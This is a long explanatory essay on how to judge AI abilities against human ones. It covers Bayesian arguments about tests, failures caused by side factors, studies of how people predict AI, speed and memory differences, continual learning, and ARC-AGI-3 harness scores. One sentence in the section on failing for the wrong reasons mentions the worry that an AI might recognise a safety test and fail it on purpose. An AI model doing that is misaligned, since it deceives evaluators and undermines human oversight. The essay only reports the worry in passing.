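Each line is a weighted average of the chances of understanding with and without the feature. By part 1, the two averages must be equal, because if passing is no evidence of understanding or its absence, then failing isn't either. But by parts 2 and 3, both chances in the upper line are higher than their counterparts in the lower line. Part 4 implies that, among systems that pass, the chance is higher with the feature than without it. The averages can therefore be equal only if the upper line puts less weight on the chance with the feature. This means that P(A | E) < P(A | not-E), so a system that fails the test is more likely to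 have the special feature than one that passes.

In an invented example, 80% of passing systems with grounding understand language, as do 20% of passing systems without it. Among failing systems, the figures are 60% and 10%. If a quarter of the passing systems have grounding, 35% of all passing systems understand language (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%). For 35% of the failing systems to understand language too, half of them must have grounding. As Rushing says, a rubbish bin would become more likely to have symbol grounding after it failed to answer our questions.

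He attributes the problem to a conflict between the rule and the sceptics' own view of causes. They think that grounding makes understanding possible and that understanding produces good answers. If so, good answers should be some evidence of both. The rule instead treats answers and understanding like two independent coin tosses connected to a bell that rings if either coin lands heads. The result of one toss is evidence about the other only once we know whether the bell rang.

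The derivation is valid, so sceptics can avoid its conclusion only by rejecting one of the four parts. Rushing considers dropping part 2, 3 or 4 and finds each option unattractive. Part 3 is false for anyone who thinks grounding is strictly necessary, since the chance of understanding without it is then zero and cannot fall further. But rejecting part 3 does not save the rule, because parts 1 and 2 lead to the same absurd conclusion as long as the feature has some chance of being present.

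The argument depends mainly on Part 1, which a sceptic need not accept. Someone who is certain that language models lack grounding, and that understanding requires it, can say that passing a test is no evidence that a model understands. They avoid the absurdity, because for them the chance of grounding is zero whether a model passes or fails. But they also have to say that failing is no evidence against understanding, and Marcus, Bender and Koller all cite failures as evidence. Someone who is less certain has to accept success as at least weak evidence of grounding. Rushing is right that nobody can consistently treat failure as evidence against an ability while treating success on the same test as no evidence for it.

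### Letting behaviour count a little

The obvious repair is to say that behaviour gives very little evidence, rather than none. Rushing finds something like this in the work of the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who argued in 2023 that successes and failures both tell us little about whether language models can serve as models of human language until we know how they work inside. Let passing raise the probability of understanding by a small amount ε. Then

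P(H | E) − P(H | not-E) = ε ÷ P(not-E).

If the right-hand side is also tiny, passing and failing lead to nearly the same belief about understanding. Rushing proves that passing can then count in favour of grounding only if it makes little difference to the chance of understanding among systems with grounding, among systems without it, or both. He thinks most cases will not meet this condition, so the old absurdity usually still follows. If the right-hand side is not tiny, failure must be very rare, and he objects that the sceptic would then have to regard sophisticated behaviour as commonplace.

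This argument is much weaker than his first. A sceptic expects behaviour to be weak evidence about systems without grounding, so the exception in Rushing's proof is the case the sceptic has in mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 language models, only 50 have grounding. Of those 50, 45 pass the test and 5 fail, and 40 of those that pass and 2 of those that fail understand language. Of the other 950, 760 pass by imitating human text, but only one of these understands language, and none of the 190 that fail do.

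An imaginary model chosen at random has a 4.3% chance of understanding language. If it passes the test, that chance rises to 5.1%, and the chance that it has grounding rises from 5% to 5.6%. If it fails, both chances fall. These numbers satisfy all the conditions of the weaker rule without leading to an absurd conclusion. Most of the imaginary models pass, which is consistent with the sceptic's view because fluent answers are common among systems trained on human writing, even though they are rare among objects such as tables and rubbish bins.

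The sceptics' caution is therefore defensible as a claim about likelihoods. Success is weak evidence of an ability when a system without it would have succeeded almost as often. But this is not a general rule about behaviour, because the strength of the evidence depends on the test. Far fewer of the 760 imitators would pass a test that nobody could pass by imitation, so passing it would be much stronger evidence that a model has the ability.

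Rushing's own proposal is close to this. He would have people list the causal models that might explain a behaviour, weigh them by how probable they are, and ask what each implies about the ability:

P(H | E) = the sum, over all causal models M, of P(H | E, M) × P(M | E).

In the Breakout case, one causal model might be that the program learned what walls are, and another that it learned responses to particular screen arrangements. Both predict success in the original game, but only the first predicts success after a small change. Unexpected behaviour should also make people revise their causal models. Rushing criticises Mitchell for urging AI researchers to consult cognitive scientists but not urging cognitive scientists to revise their own theories when an AI does something surprising.

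But his proposal doesn't remove the bias that worried the sceptics. A person who readily sees minds will probably give too much weight to the causal model that includes one. Guarding against this bias requires tests for which the rival models predict different results.

### Failing for the wrong reasons

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers have become so wary of seeing human qualities in AI that they now make the opposite mistake. They often distinguish performance from competence only when a system succeeds. They accept that a success might be shallow, but take a failure to show that the ability is missing. One of the two errors Millière and Rathkopf describe is *auxiliary oversight*, which means ignoring the side factors that can make a competent system fail.

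The wording of a test can be one such factor. Hu and Frank (2024) used two methods to test whether a language model distinguishes "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They asked the model which sentence was better, and they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for tests of whether a model can track someone's false belief. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still give the correct ending a higher probability than the incorrect one.

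A model may also lack enough computation for the problem. Many models do better at mathematics when they can write out more reasoning first, much as a student may need pen and paper. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few internal steps it preferred "jars", but after more steps it settled on "glow sticks".

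One process inside a network can interfere with another. Researchers found that a small network had learned a general method for adding numbers on a clock face but kept scoring low on new sums until further training removed the answers it had memorised. Some researchers also worry that a system might recognise a safety test and fail it deliberately. Rushing mentions this possibility but sets it aside.

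Defenders of AI can excuse any failure by naming a side factor. A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell a side factor from a lack of ability. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they have a tool, such as a program that counts for them.

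Millière and Rathkopf ask whether a failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from some other part. That is a sensible standard, but applying it requires looking inside the network, which researchers can do only to a limited extent. Webb's explanation can at least be checked from outside. If counting was the problem, a model with a counting tool should recover on the shuffled puzzles, and one that still fails is probably missing something else. The phrase "under ideal conditions" in Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence also needs care. Ideal conditions for a student can include paper but not the answers, and an AI user has to decide which of these a particular kind of help resembles.

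The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should take each side's constraints into account, as researchers who compare animal species already try to do. For example, an animal that sees a mark on itself in a mirror may not remove it because it doesn't care about the mark, even if it recognises itself. Lampinen's experiment applied the same idea by giving the models some of the preparation people had received.

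### Succeeding in a non-human way

The other error Millière and Rathkopf describe is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a system lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They compare a network that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition unlike ours. The first can't really add, because it would fail on a sum missing from its table, but the second can, however strange its method. Prediction depends on how widely a method works, and the Breakout system failed because its method was too narrow.

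Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for the search, but not as a condition that every mind must meet. A critic may object that humans must be the standard because they are the only clear example of language-driven thought. But if someone defines an ability partly by the biological material that produces it, a computer lacks it by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Bender and Koller can avoid this problem by treating grounding as a hypothesis about why certain systems will fail, rather than as part of the definition of understanding.

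People may also hold machines to standards that humans don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this *anthropofabulation*: judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a neural network while excusing human slips as performance errors.

Scott Alexander satirized this double standard in *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, a 2025 dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. God praises the mathematician Terence Tao, and the demon Iblis replies that humans only seem to understand mathematics. Iblis says they can solve the kinds of problems they met in school but become hopelessly confused by an unfamiliar problem with the same structure. He finds people who say that a pound of bricks weighs more than a pound of a lighter material, and concludes that they are matching superficial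 features of the text "without any kind of world-model". He asks a woman with a doctorate to draw a map of Europe from memory and is appalled by what she draws. God responds with the excuses an AI developer might make, such as that the human had no scratchpad or that Iblis was using an obsolete version.

The joke shows that a single silly mistake doesn't prove that a system understands nothing, since humans would fail by that standard. But AI may make such mistakes for different reasons than people do. We have plenty of other evidence about what someone with a doctorate can do, and it outweighs her bad map. We may have much less evidence to weigh against a new AI system's mistakes. Developers also make the excuses that God makes in the joke, and each excuse would need a test like the one Lampinen ran.

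### How people predict what AI can do

The disputes so far have been among researchers, but in *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested which default ordinary people use. They hypothesized that people project human difficulty onto AI, expecting tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too.

The study used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school test in mathematics and science, and measured each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model by 2025, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success on these questions was unrelated to how hard people found them, so a good forecaster would have ignored human difficulty when predicting its answers.

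The experimenters then paid participants for accurate predictions of either a randomly chosen human's answers (222 participants) or ChatGPT's (911 participants). Both groups expected less success on questions that were harder for people, but the relationship was about half as steep for ChatGPT (a slope of −0.32, against −0.65 for a human). People therefore presumed that AI was similar to humans, though less strongly than they presumed this of another person. Participants also saw one right or wrong answer to a different question and then revised their prediction. Their expectations fell more after a mistake on an easy question than on a hard one, and rose more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one.

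This is a reasonable way to judge a person, because someone who fails an easy question will probably fail the hard ones too. It is also a defensible first guess about an unfamiliar machine. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may fall back on what they know about humans because they have little else to go on. Judging a machine this way becomes a mistake if people continue after seeing that the pattern doesn't hold.

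Another experiment tested this by giving participants practice. Over 60 rounds, they assigned questions to humans or to the AI. Half the rounds had questions that were easy for people, and half had hard ones. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. The best policy was to use humans for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones, which averaged 72% success, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything.

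For 59 participants, the experimenters gave the AI a name and made its answers appear as if someone were typing them. For another 58, they presented it as a "black box". At the end, 34% of the named-AI group chose the AI for both easy and hard questions, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the named-AI group and 73% of the black-box group. Some participants seem to have reasoned that an AI that beats humans at hard questions must also beat them at easy ones. The groups were small, and the difference in choosing the best policy only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

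The last experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. Someone who asks which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install it, or which brand of baby food is best. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 450 parents or expectant parents the more human kind of mistake, and showed a similar number equally useless answers of the stranger kind. The stranger mistakes reduced people's belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the human ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the group that saw the stranger mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, against 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% and 3.3% respectively went on to use it, or roughly 6 and 15 people, so the evidence about actual use is limited.

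In a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, which Dreyfuss and Raux discuss, people who saw how a language model did at mathematics drew conclusions about its ability in physics but not in literature. They would probably judge a person the same way, and the result suggests that many would not infer skill at ethics from skill at physics. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence that they weren't. The two findings are compatible if people expect related abilities to go together and are slow to learn that in AI they may not.

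Newer systems may be no easier to predict. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites an exercise in which people did only slightly better than chance at guessing which tasks GPT-4 would get right, and another study in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. Vafa and colleagues likewise found that predictions could be inaccurate, especially for larger models. This may be because more capable systems give more impressive answers to hard questions, so people who judge them as they would a person trust them too much on easy ones.

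## How differences in hardware, architecture and inference affect ability

When people have no better way to predict an AI's answers, they go by how hard the task is for humans. An obvious alternative is to look at how the AI is built, and people who presume difference usually start there. But a physical difference matters to this dispute only if it makes some task easier or harder, and a few of the most impressive differences have less effect than one might expect.

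### Speed, size and energy

A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second. Transistors on a chip can switch billions of times a second, and the signals between them travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The skull limits the size of a brain, while a company can keep adding chips. The brain has a clear advantage in energy use, since it runs on about 20 watts and a single AI chip in a data centre uses several hundred or more.

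Running a large network takes so many operations that machines lose most of their advantage over people in thinking speed, which on these figures would be a factor of millions. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that a neuron takes several milliseconds to respond, so someone who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. Large language models often have around a hundred layers, so they go through a roughly similar number of sequential steps for one token, though they may take only a hundredth of a second.

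A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 6,000 a minute. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is 4,500 words a minute, about 30 times the rate of normal speech. The extra speed increases how much the model writes in an hour but does not change the quality of each sentence. Speed adds to ability when there is a deadline, or when the model can use the spare time to check and redo its work.

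Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, expects speed to matter most in AI research. In CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), he argues that the research will accelerate as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. That is plausible for writing code but less so for experiments that take a month no matter who runs them. In physical work, AI can even be slower than people. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which OpenAI's Astra controlled real robotic arms and had to stand three bottles upright, a task that would take most people a few seconds. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. When the testers let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for another response each time, it succeeded in all 10 attempts,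 with a median time of 4 minutes.

Size is a poor guide to ability. Brains still have orders of magnitude more connections than any leading model, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, yet the models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people.

### A thousand copies

A trained model is a file of weights, so a company with one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Human skill cannot be copied this way, so each new surgeon takes a decade or more to train.

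A thousand copies of the model above would write 4.5 million words a minute. *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's claim that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel laureates. Running more copies increases output, but whether it also increases ability depends on the task.

Suppose each copy of a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem, and a computer can check the proofs. If the copies' chances are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. But the copies have identical weights and tend to fail on the same theorems. If "1%" means that the model always proves one theorem in a hundred and never proves the other 99, then a thousand copies still prove one in a hundred. Real models fall between these two cases. Without a checker, the copies can only vote, and if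 60% of them make the same mistake, adding more copies makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Some work also has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that each depend on the one before, adding copies cannot make the project go more than ten times faster. Other work allows only one attempt. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a thousand agents can each try a different fix on an identical copy of a software project, but cannot do the same with a court case or an election. He is explaining why AI trains slowly in such fields, but the same limit applies when a lawyer uses AI at a trial, because there is only one jury.

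Copying helps AI most in mathematics and programming, because computers can check answers in those fields and restart a problem from the same point. Anyone who presumes that AI will resemble humans in ability has to say whether they are comparing humans with one copy of an AI or with a thousand.

### Counting letters

Tokens make it hard for language models to count letters, a weakness with no close human equivalent. One of OpenAI's tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, divides "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives a number for each token, and nothing in the number for "berry" shows that the token contains two r's. To count the r's, the model must have learned from its training text that "str" has one, "aw" none and "berry" two, and must then add these counts. In 2024, users found that leading chatbots often said the word has two r's.

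A model can count the letters in "strawberry" by first writing the word out as s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y, which makes each letter a separate token, and then keeping a tally. A model with a code interpreter can instead run one line of code. Newer models that reason in writing usually get such questions right. Tokenization lowers ability at spelling, letter puzzles and some arithmetic, since long numbers are also split into chunks, but it has little effect on tasks that depend on what words mean. The well-known failure to count the r's in "strawberry" was therefore good evidence about how models handle letters, but very poor evidence about their ability in physics.

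### Thinking in writing

A person can stop and think before speaking, but a model does about the same amount of computation for every token. It sends the text through its layers once, whether the next token finishes a nursery rhyme or a long calculation.

Suppose a coin is under one of five cups in a row, and a text lists 500 swaps. To name the coin's final position straight away, a language model would have to follow every swap in a single pass. Its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in a pass when each step depends on the last, so if the list is long enough, it has to guess. But if it writes down the coin's position after each swap, it has to follow only one swap per pass. The written text serves as memory, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the calculation.

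The 2024 post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites mathematical proofs that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out general step-by-step reasoning if they write out intermediate steps. The post adds that these proofs don't show that a model trained to predict text will learn to do this. At the time, models did badly at rearranging stacks of coloured blocks, and their scores fell to almost nothing when researchers disguised the problem with unfamiliar words. The post's author thought this might be a basic limit of language models. A few months later, OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, did much better on both the plain and the disguised versions, and the author moved a long way towards thinking that language models can reason generally.

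That history is a reason for caution about inferring permanent limits from architecture. People who inferred such limits were right that a single pass is too short for some problems, but developers found a way to use more passes. OpenAI had also trained o1 to reason at length, so the change wasn't only in inference.

### What a model keeps

A model's context window is the amount of text it can use at once. ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists windows of about a million tokens for all ten of the top-rated general models. That is roughly 750,000 words, more than anyone could remember word for word. This gives models an advantage at tasks such as finding a contradiction between two distant pages of a contract. But by Patel's figures, a million tokens holds only about an hour of video, and a job lasts much longer than that.

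Memory is the obstacle to longer context windows. For every token in the window, the model stores intermediate results that it needs to produce later tokens. Patel puts this at 320 kilobytes a token for Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes. The same model's weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token it saw in training. The model therefore keeps its context in far more detail than its training data, which is compressed about 35 million times more per token.

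A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so nothing moves from the detailed store to the compressed one. *Transformer* compares a chatbot that relies on saved notes to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Patel has tried for years to build language-model tools for tasks like picking the best clips from a transcript. He says the models do "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he still hires people because he can't help a model improve as he could an employee.

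### The dispute over continual learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. The simple method would be to keep adjusting the weights during use, but new training tends to overwrite what earlier training stored. Researchers have known about this problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, for more than 35 years. The brain seems to avoid it by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and fairly separately from one another, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

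In 2026 AI researchers disagreed about whether models need to learn on the job as people do. Amodei told Patel in February that they may not. A new programmer can take six months to understand a company's code, but a model reads the code into its context and starts work. He describes this as a slightly weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job, and thinks that together with ordinary training it may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the case by analogy with aeroplanes, which engineers built without learning to flap wings.

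*When Memories Get Good* calculates how long a model could keep adding notes to its context window. In its example, a model with a million-token window uses half of it for each task and writes 1,000 tokens of notes afterwards. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then, on the post's assumptions, the developer is about to release a better model, which can start from the notes.

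Patel replied to Amodei that programming is a special case, because the code is already a written record of what a newcomer has to learn, and few other jobs have such a record. In his June essay he doubts that notes can convey a skill at all, and imagines a music school where each pupil tries the saxophone once, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next beginner. He also thinks human learning depends on compression. People forget most of what happened at work and keep a few good intuitions, whereas a context window keeps everything.

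Amodei and Patel may both be right, but about different jobs. A model should do well at jobs whose requirements someone has written down, and badly at jobs that depend on judgement learned through practice. That would explain why Amodei sees engineers at Anthropic who no longer write any code, while Patel still employs people to choose clips.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants a different kind of system. The notes to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* report his view that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". Demonstrations of continual learning have been small so far. Researchers at MIT had a model with a billion weights write its own training notes and update itself on them. It went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to over 70%, according to Mint's *Who should be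 held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*. Google's Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly, as the brain may do, but its largest test model had only 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

Patel favours self-distillation. After a long session, the developer trains the original model to make the same predictions without the session in its context as it made with it. He imagines doing this for every copy and pooling the results. Each copy would then learn from the experience of all the others, which would turn the present weakness into an advantage that no human profession has. Abilities would also become harder to measure, because the model would keep learning after it was tested for release.

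Nobody knows when this will work at scale. Amodei saw a good chance of it within a year or two. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander responds to people who think general intelligence must be far off because it will require an invention as important as the transformer. He uses *Lindy's Law*, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years has a T ÷ (T + t) chance of lasting another t. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so there is a 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, chance that its successor is more than three years away and a 25% chance that it comes sooner. The calculation is a useful counter to the assumption that needing a breakthrough means waiting decades, but it estimates the rate of breakthroughs from a single interval and doesn't account for how hard this problem is.

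### Why different machinery might reach the same solutions

Alexander's essay also contains a short argument for similarity. The brain is a neural network and has general intelligence, so neural networks can have general intelligence. But this does not show that the networks companies build today will have the same abilities as the brain.

A stronger version of this argument is that the world determines the solution, because any system that learns to predict or act in it must find the same regularities. If there are only a few efficient ways to represent those regularities, good learners will arrive at similar representations, whatever the learners are made of. For example, image-recognition networks trained on photographs develop detectors for edges at particular angles, much like cells that physiologists had already found in the visual cortex of cats.

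In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared many image networks with recordings from the monkey brain, and found that the networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language in 2021. They tested 43 language models against brain recordings from people reading or listening, and the best models accounted for nearly all the predictable variation in some datasets.

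Both results now look weaker. Drew Linsley and colleagues found in 2023 that newer image networks, though far more accurate, were no better at predicting the monkey neurons. If so, machines may have resembled brains more as they approached human accuracy than after they passed it. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined some of the language recordings in 2024. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later, but earlier researchers had split neighbouring moments between the data they used to fit their predictions and the data they used to test them. With that split, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

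Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024 that the representations inside AI models are converging. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether items close together in one model were also close together in the other. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. However, the best match scored only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. They also acknowledged that models may look alike because the same community builds them for the same chips and judges them by human standards. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued in 2026 that larger networks score higher on some of these measures merely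 because of their size. After they corrected for this, models still matched in which items were close together, but most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared.

This evidence supports a modest presumption that AI and humans have similar concepts. A model that handles physics well probably represents force and mass in some way that a physicist could recognise. But the evidence is a poor guide to how capable or reliable a model is, because two systems with the same concepts can perform very differently if one of them loses track of its reasoning every few seconds.

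### One model, two scores

In September 2026 that happened in a well-known test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells with no instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, scores each completed level by how few actions the player used compared with people:

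level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels count for nothing, and a cap limits the credit for beating people. When the foundation launched the test in March, the best model scored 0.5%.

The test software at first gave models very little help. The foundation reasoned that a generally intelligent system should not need special preparation, and its early trials supported this view. Researchers at Duke University then wrote a harness with three of the games in mind. On a variant of one game, the harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the score stayed at 0%. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grids well enough. The lack of improvement on the other game suggests that much of the skill came from the people who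 wrote the harness.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported a different problem. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 frames. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it (compaction), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

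ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported the next model's results on games the foundation keeps private. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting the record. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

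| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's weights were the same in every run. With reasoning off, it did far better in the Provider Adapter harness than at full effort in the Standard one, a comparison that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also makes. There should be little private reasoning to keep when reasoning is off, so the way the harness handled the game's history probably explains much of the difference.

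Press reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison for progress between the two models is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% score is more informative about what Astra can do, because the features that let a model keep a record of its own thoughts are useful for any long task. If a harness had game strategies written into it, the score would partly reflect its programmers' abilities. Millière and Rathkopf would probably call the lost reasoning a side factor that hid a real competence.

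Other high scores need more caution. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 99% with two Anthropic models and a harness called Schema. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. But the public games are easier than the private ones, ARC Prize did not verify the result, and Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, then kept the better score.

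### What a fair match would be

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it gave each game to ten members of the public and considered it for the test only if at least two finished it. The human baseline for a level is roughly the number of actions taken by the middle performer among those who completed it, so a score of 100% describes a typical successful player. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48%. By that estimate, Astra beat the average tester in both harnesses, but it matched the successful players only in the Provider Adapter harness. In that harness, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in using fewer actions.

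The test conditions also differed. People had no instructions, code interpreter or scratch pad, and they had to stop after 30 minutes. The AI had no such time limit, but in the March version the software stopped it once it had used five times the human number of actions. People could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter harness is closer to the human conditions on memory. However, its verbatim record of earlier moves is also rather like the scratch pad that people lacked.

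Costs are harder to compare. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. It also prices the electricity a brain uses at 0.067 cents a game, and suggests this is the closer comparison. That seems unfair to the AI, because OpenAI's price helps pay for chips and buildings as well as power, while the brain figure leaves out two decades of food and schooling.

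The right test conditions depend on the purpose of the comparison. An employer choosing between a person and an AI should let each use whatever they would use at work, and compare the cost and time of a finished job. A scientist who wants to know whether a model can infer unfamiliar rules should remove outside tools from both the model and the human, but let both keep their memory. Maudlin wanted to take the phone away from the human in such comparisons. By the same reasoning, the AI should be tested without its code interpreter, but making it forget its plan after every move would be more like testing a person with amnesia.

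## How differences in training affect ability

A tester can give a person and an AI the same tools and memory, but not the same history. Evolution selected the person's genes for reproductive success over hundreds of millions of years, and a few decades of experience then adjusted the connections in the person's brain. A language model is trained to predict text and then trained further with reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks that a computer can check.

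### Evolution as training or as design

People disagree about whether a model's training corresponds mainly to human evolution or to childhood. Some treat evolution as a training run, because it changed genes by trial and error in ways that favored reproduction, much as training changes a model's weights in ways that improve its predictions. On this view, a newborn already resembles a trained model, and childhood is a short final stage of training. Others compare evolution to the work of AI researchers, who try out architectures and training methods and keep what works. In that comparison, evolution produced the learner, and childhood corresponds to training.

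The genome's small capacity supports the design view. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of one of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The AI model Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, more than a thousand times as much. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit on the genome the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. The genome is too small to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so it must contain rules for growing and adjusting them. But Zador also thought that compact rules can produce a lot of skill. A colt, for example, walks within hours of birth, before it could have learned by practice.

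AI models can be called slow learners if human training covers only a single lifetime, but extremely quick ones if it also includes evolution. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, and that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹. Developers have already used more computation than the first figure to train the largest models, but far less than the second.

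Whether evolution counts as training also affects which abilities one should expect of AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because perception and movement had evolved over a very long time, and abstract reasoning only recently. If that evolution was a form of training, no model has had the same training, so its strengths should differ from ours. But a machine that learns from similar material might end up with similar abilities if evolution only gave people a general ability to learn.

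Bentham's Bulldog's analogy between evolution and AI development raises the same question. Evolution produced philosophers by producing brains that learn from years of talking and reading. The analogy supports the case for AI only if a model's way of learning is about as general as a brain's.

This dispute matters when asking whether humans or models learn better from scratch, because no human starts from scratch. It does not need to be settled to predict how quickly a finished system will pick up an unfamiliar task, since trained models can be compared with adults as they are.

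### The arithmetic of data

In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues put the amount of language from which a child can learn to talk at less than 100 million words. They said that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Recent models use more still. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, gives a total of about 12.5 trillion tokens, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the totals for several others. At three-quarters of a word per token, they compare with a child's 100 million words as follows:

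| Model | Training tokens | Approximate words | Multiple of a child's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 9.4 trillion | 94,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.8 trillion | 11.1 trillion | 111,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 11.6 trillion | 116,000 |
| GLM-4.5 | 23 trillion | 17.3 trillion | 173,000 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 27 trillion | 270,000 |

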